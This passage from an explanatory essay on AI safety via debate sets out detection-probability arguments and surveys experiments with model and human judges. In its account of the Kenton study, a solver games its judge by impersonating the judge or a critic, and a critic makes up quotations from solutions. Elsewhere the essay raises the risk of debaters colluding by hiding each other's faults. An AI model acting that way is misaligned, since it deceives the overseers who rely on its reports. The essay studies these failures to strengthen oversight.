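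The conclusion also has to follow from the steps. The employer only needs to count good records, but a debate judge may not know how several findings bear on a larger question. In Li and colleagues' protocol, everyone agrees at the start on how the answers to the sub-claims determine the answer to the main claim. The judge can refuse to consider a breakdown that is too hard to verify, even if it is correct.

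### When the opponent misses the flaw

Suppose a false argument has n steps and exactly one of them is false. The opponent finds it with probability q. If the opponent finds nothing, the judge checks one step at random. The probability of detecting the flaw is then

q + (1 − q)/n.

This probability is 1/n when q = 0, the chance that one random check exposes a single lie, and when q = 1 the judge always detects the flaw. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the opponent finds the flaw 90 percent of the time, the probability is 0.9 + 0.1/1,000 = 0.9001, nearly all of it due to the opponent. To raise it to about 0.91, the judge would need to check about 100 random steps instead of one, or have an opponent who finds the flaw 91 percent of the time. In an obfuscated argument, where nobody can locate the flaw, q is close to zero and the probability falls to about 1 in 1,000.

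If the opponent can miss a flaw, the judge also has to consider how common true claims are. Suppose he hears 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true, and each false claim has one false step among 1,000. With a detection probability of 0.9001, about 95 false claims survive along with the 50 true ones, so he would make fewer mistakes by rejecting everything. Accepting every surviving claim is better only if more than about 9 percent of all claims are true. With a perfect opponent, this proportion does not matter because every surviving claim is true.

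In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether language models can fill these roles. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody criticises it. They scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. They also examined transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had verified the answer itself.

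| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge verifies, consultancy | Judge verifies, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

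The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, so it had little to contribute. These judges also verified less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

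Most of the gain came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, which fits the derivation's result that the opponent only has to speak once. But these critics were free to agree with the proposer and were not trained to win.

### When the opponent invents a flaw

An opponent who always wants rejection has reason to find real flaws but also to allege false ones. False allegations do no harm if the check is reliable, since the judge looks at the disputed step and sees that it is correct. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, the opponent can dispute correct steps that the judge is likely to misjudge.

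Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly rejecting each, independently of the others. If he checks a random step, he rejects the argument 0.1 percent of the time. If an opponent picks the step and can predict which ones the judge will get wrong, the judge rejects the argument whenever there is at least one such step, which happens 63 percent of the time. The judge therefore has to be much more reliable when an opponent picks the step than when it is picked at random.

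Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed both sides of this incentive in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. The judge saw the solution and the critique but not the private reasoning behind them.

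Without a critic, the solver learned to win over the judge without being right. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. A solver trained on the known correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

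The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, although this could also stop it from explaining a subtle error. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic often made up quotations from the solution.

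With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. A rebuttal therefore seems most useful when the judge cannot tell without help that an objection is false.

Kenton and colleagues' judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right, which is harder than checking one step. A solution can contain an error and still reach the right answer, so a judge that had seen a genuine flaw might still have to solve the problem itself. In the derivation, by contrast, one false aspect is enough to reject the report because an honest speaker never needs to include one.

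### Debates about selected facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple kind of debate, called a *feature debate*, in which nobody makes a full report. The world is a long list of features, and the question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge calculates the expected answer given the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer wins.

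The judge can verify only one feature. Kovařík and Carey assume that this is enough to keep every revealed value honest, because the opponent would point out any lie. But the debaters still choose which true facts to reveal, so the judge still faces the selection problem.

If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them and the judge reaches the right answer. With one more relevant feature, the judge's error can be as large as possible in the worst case, and for some questions it averages 1/2. Suppose a claim is true only if ten features all equal 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All ten do equal 1, but Alice can reveal only five. Bob reveals only irrelevant features, so the judge gives the claim a probability of 1/32, although it is true. If Alice could instead report all ten values and let Bob dispute one, he would have no false value to dispute.

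Other questions cause different trouble:

- If the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is even, the judge stays at 1/2 until he has seen every relevant feature.
- If 1s are rare, he keeps expecting to see no more of them. Each new one reverses his opinion, and he is confident every time.
- Bob can reveal an unlikely problem that seems to defeat Alice's claim, forcing her to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that fixes it. With enough such problems, she runs out of turns before she can make her own case.

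The debaters' selection of facts can mislead the judge even when each fact is independent evidence. Suppose the judge starts at even odds on Alice's claim. One fact multiplies the odds in her favour by eight, and six other facts each halve them. With two turns each, Alice shows her one strong fact and Bob shows two of his six. The odds are then two to one for Alice, a probability of 67 percent. If the judge saw all seven facts, the odds would be eight to one against her, or 11 percent.

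Some of these errors come from how the judge interprets the evidence. Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge treats each fact as if nobody had selected it, like the listener who takes a score of 0.6 at face value. In the majority-of-three example with one turn each, six states have both good and bad records. In those states, Alice shows a good record and Bob shows a bad one, which leaves the judge's belief at 1/2.

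A judge who announces a suitable rule in advance can decide correctly in all eight states. He puts the three jobs in numerical order in a circle, so that job 1 follows job 3. If Alice shows a good record and Bob shows a bad one, the judge accepts only if Bob's job comes immediately after Alice's.

- If only one record is bad, Bob has to show that one, and Alice can show the good record just before it.
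- If only one record is good, Alice has to show that one, and Bob can show the bad record that does not immediately follow it.
- If Alice has no good record to show, the judge rejects. If Bob has no bad record to show, the judge accepts.

This rule is another extension of Glazer and Rubinstein's approach and does not appear in Kovařík and Carey's paper. It works because the judge considers what each debater could have shown. The claim about ten features is even easier to judge, because Bob would reveal a 0 if he could, so the judge can accept the claim unless he does. When the question is whether the number of 1s is even, no single feature favours either side, so the judge learns much less from a debater's failure to show a particular value.

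Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether a debate may be going wrong by reversing the order of speaking. If this greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. But the test can miss serious errors. In the majority-of-three example, their judge ends at 1/2 whoever speaks first.

### Judges who see only part of the evidence

In the first experiment of this kind, Irving and colleagues trained a judge, a small neural network, to recognise a picture of a handwritten digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Two computer players who could see the whole picture then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them.

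| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Honest player wins, liar can change digit | Honest player wins, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name a digit in advance mattered more than having an opponent, at least with four pixels. It also reduced the effect of speaking order. In four-pixel games where the liar didn't have to name a digit, the honest player won 51.0 percent of the time when moving first and 68.4 percent when moving second. When the liar had to name one, the honest player won 83.8 percent when moving first and 86.7 percent when moving second.

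The players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, not the empty background. When the digit was a 5, an honest player therefore could not rule out an 8 by showing the gap where an 8 would have ink. As in the showing model, players could prove a fact but not its absence, and the liar often passed off a 5 as an 8.

Irving and colleagues also built a game for people in which the debaters can talk about a photo of a cat or a dog but can each reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he leaves it hidden, he in effect admits that she is right. The researchers played the game only informally, but found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew it well. The judge learned far more from what the debaters said than from the one or two pixels he saw.

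Later experiments replaced the picture with a text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) both use reading-comprehension questions about a passage that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. In the 2024 study, the judge sees only the parts of the story that the debaters quote.

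Debate tends to beat consultancy when the judge cannot see the text, but the advantage is less consistent when he can. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the benefit comes from debaters finding relevant passages for the judge, not from better verification. Debate's success with a hidden text is therefore weak evidence that it would help a judge who has all the material but cannot understand it.

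Rhetorical tricks can also sway human judges who must rely on the debaters' account. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories they had not read. Two language models first presented facts that favoured their own suspect, then argued and replied. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to earlier information. They told the models not to invent facts and applied the tricks equally often to the correct and wrong sides.

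The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six language-model judges, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. The participants also couldn't check disputed facts, and being able to do so would have given the opponent a stronger answer to a misleading argument.

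Debate can still help people who cannot check anything. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The study included 507 human judges across five experiments. By design, about half of the judges in each group began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser who argued for one answer, correct in some sessions and wrong in others, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

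Results for language-model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser for two other model judges, using claims about Covid-19 and the climate. The adviser helped the judges more than debate did when it was right but seriously harmed their judgments when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results.

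### Which advice carries over

The best-supported advice is to get the whole claim before anyone chooses what to check. Doing so reduces the probability of a mistake in the checking model and makes a perfect opponent decisive. In the digit experiment, it raised the honest player's success rate by about 25 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. The judge should ask for a claim that would settle the question if true, and not let the speaker revise it after learning which step is in dispute.

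The person making the claim should not choose which part the judge checks, because she will pick one that is true. An opponent is a better choice if he is good at finding flaws and the judge can reliably recognise them. Otherwise, choosing at random stops anyone from picking a part the judge is likely to misjudge, but it will rarely find the only flaw in a long argument.

The opponent also needs a reason to point out faults. Kovařík and Carey warn that if both debaters can earn a reward when both answers look good, they may each keep quiet about the other's faults. Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive to keep quiet, although Kenton and colleagues' critic shows that they can also encourage false accusations.

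With a perfect opponent, fixing the rule beforehand is still useful because the judge needs to settle what counts as a complete claim, how the steps support the conclusion, and what follows if a step is false. He would have no wish to break the rule, though, because only true claims survive the check. The rule matters more when the debaters show only selected facts, as the circle of three jobs illustrates.

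Numerical thresholds are harder to apply to debate judges. The threshold of 2/3 in the unit-square example assumes that every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best common threshold falls to about 0.59 if higher scores are more common, with a density of 2x at score x, and rises to about 0.73 if lower scores are more common, with a density of 2(1 − x). A debate judge seldom knows how likely arguments are to have each score, and training can change these probabilities. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the judge stayed the same, but its verdicts became less accurate as the solver learned what the judge would accept.

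A judge can at least measure how well a particular opponent and check work together. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing beforehand, on similar problems, whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. These tests need problems with known answers, which are hardest to find for the open-ended questions where people most want help from a debate.
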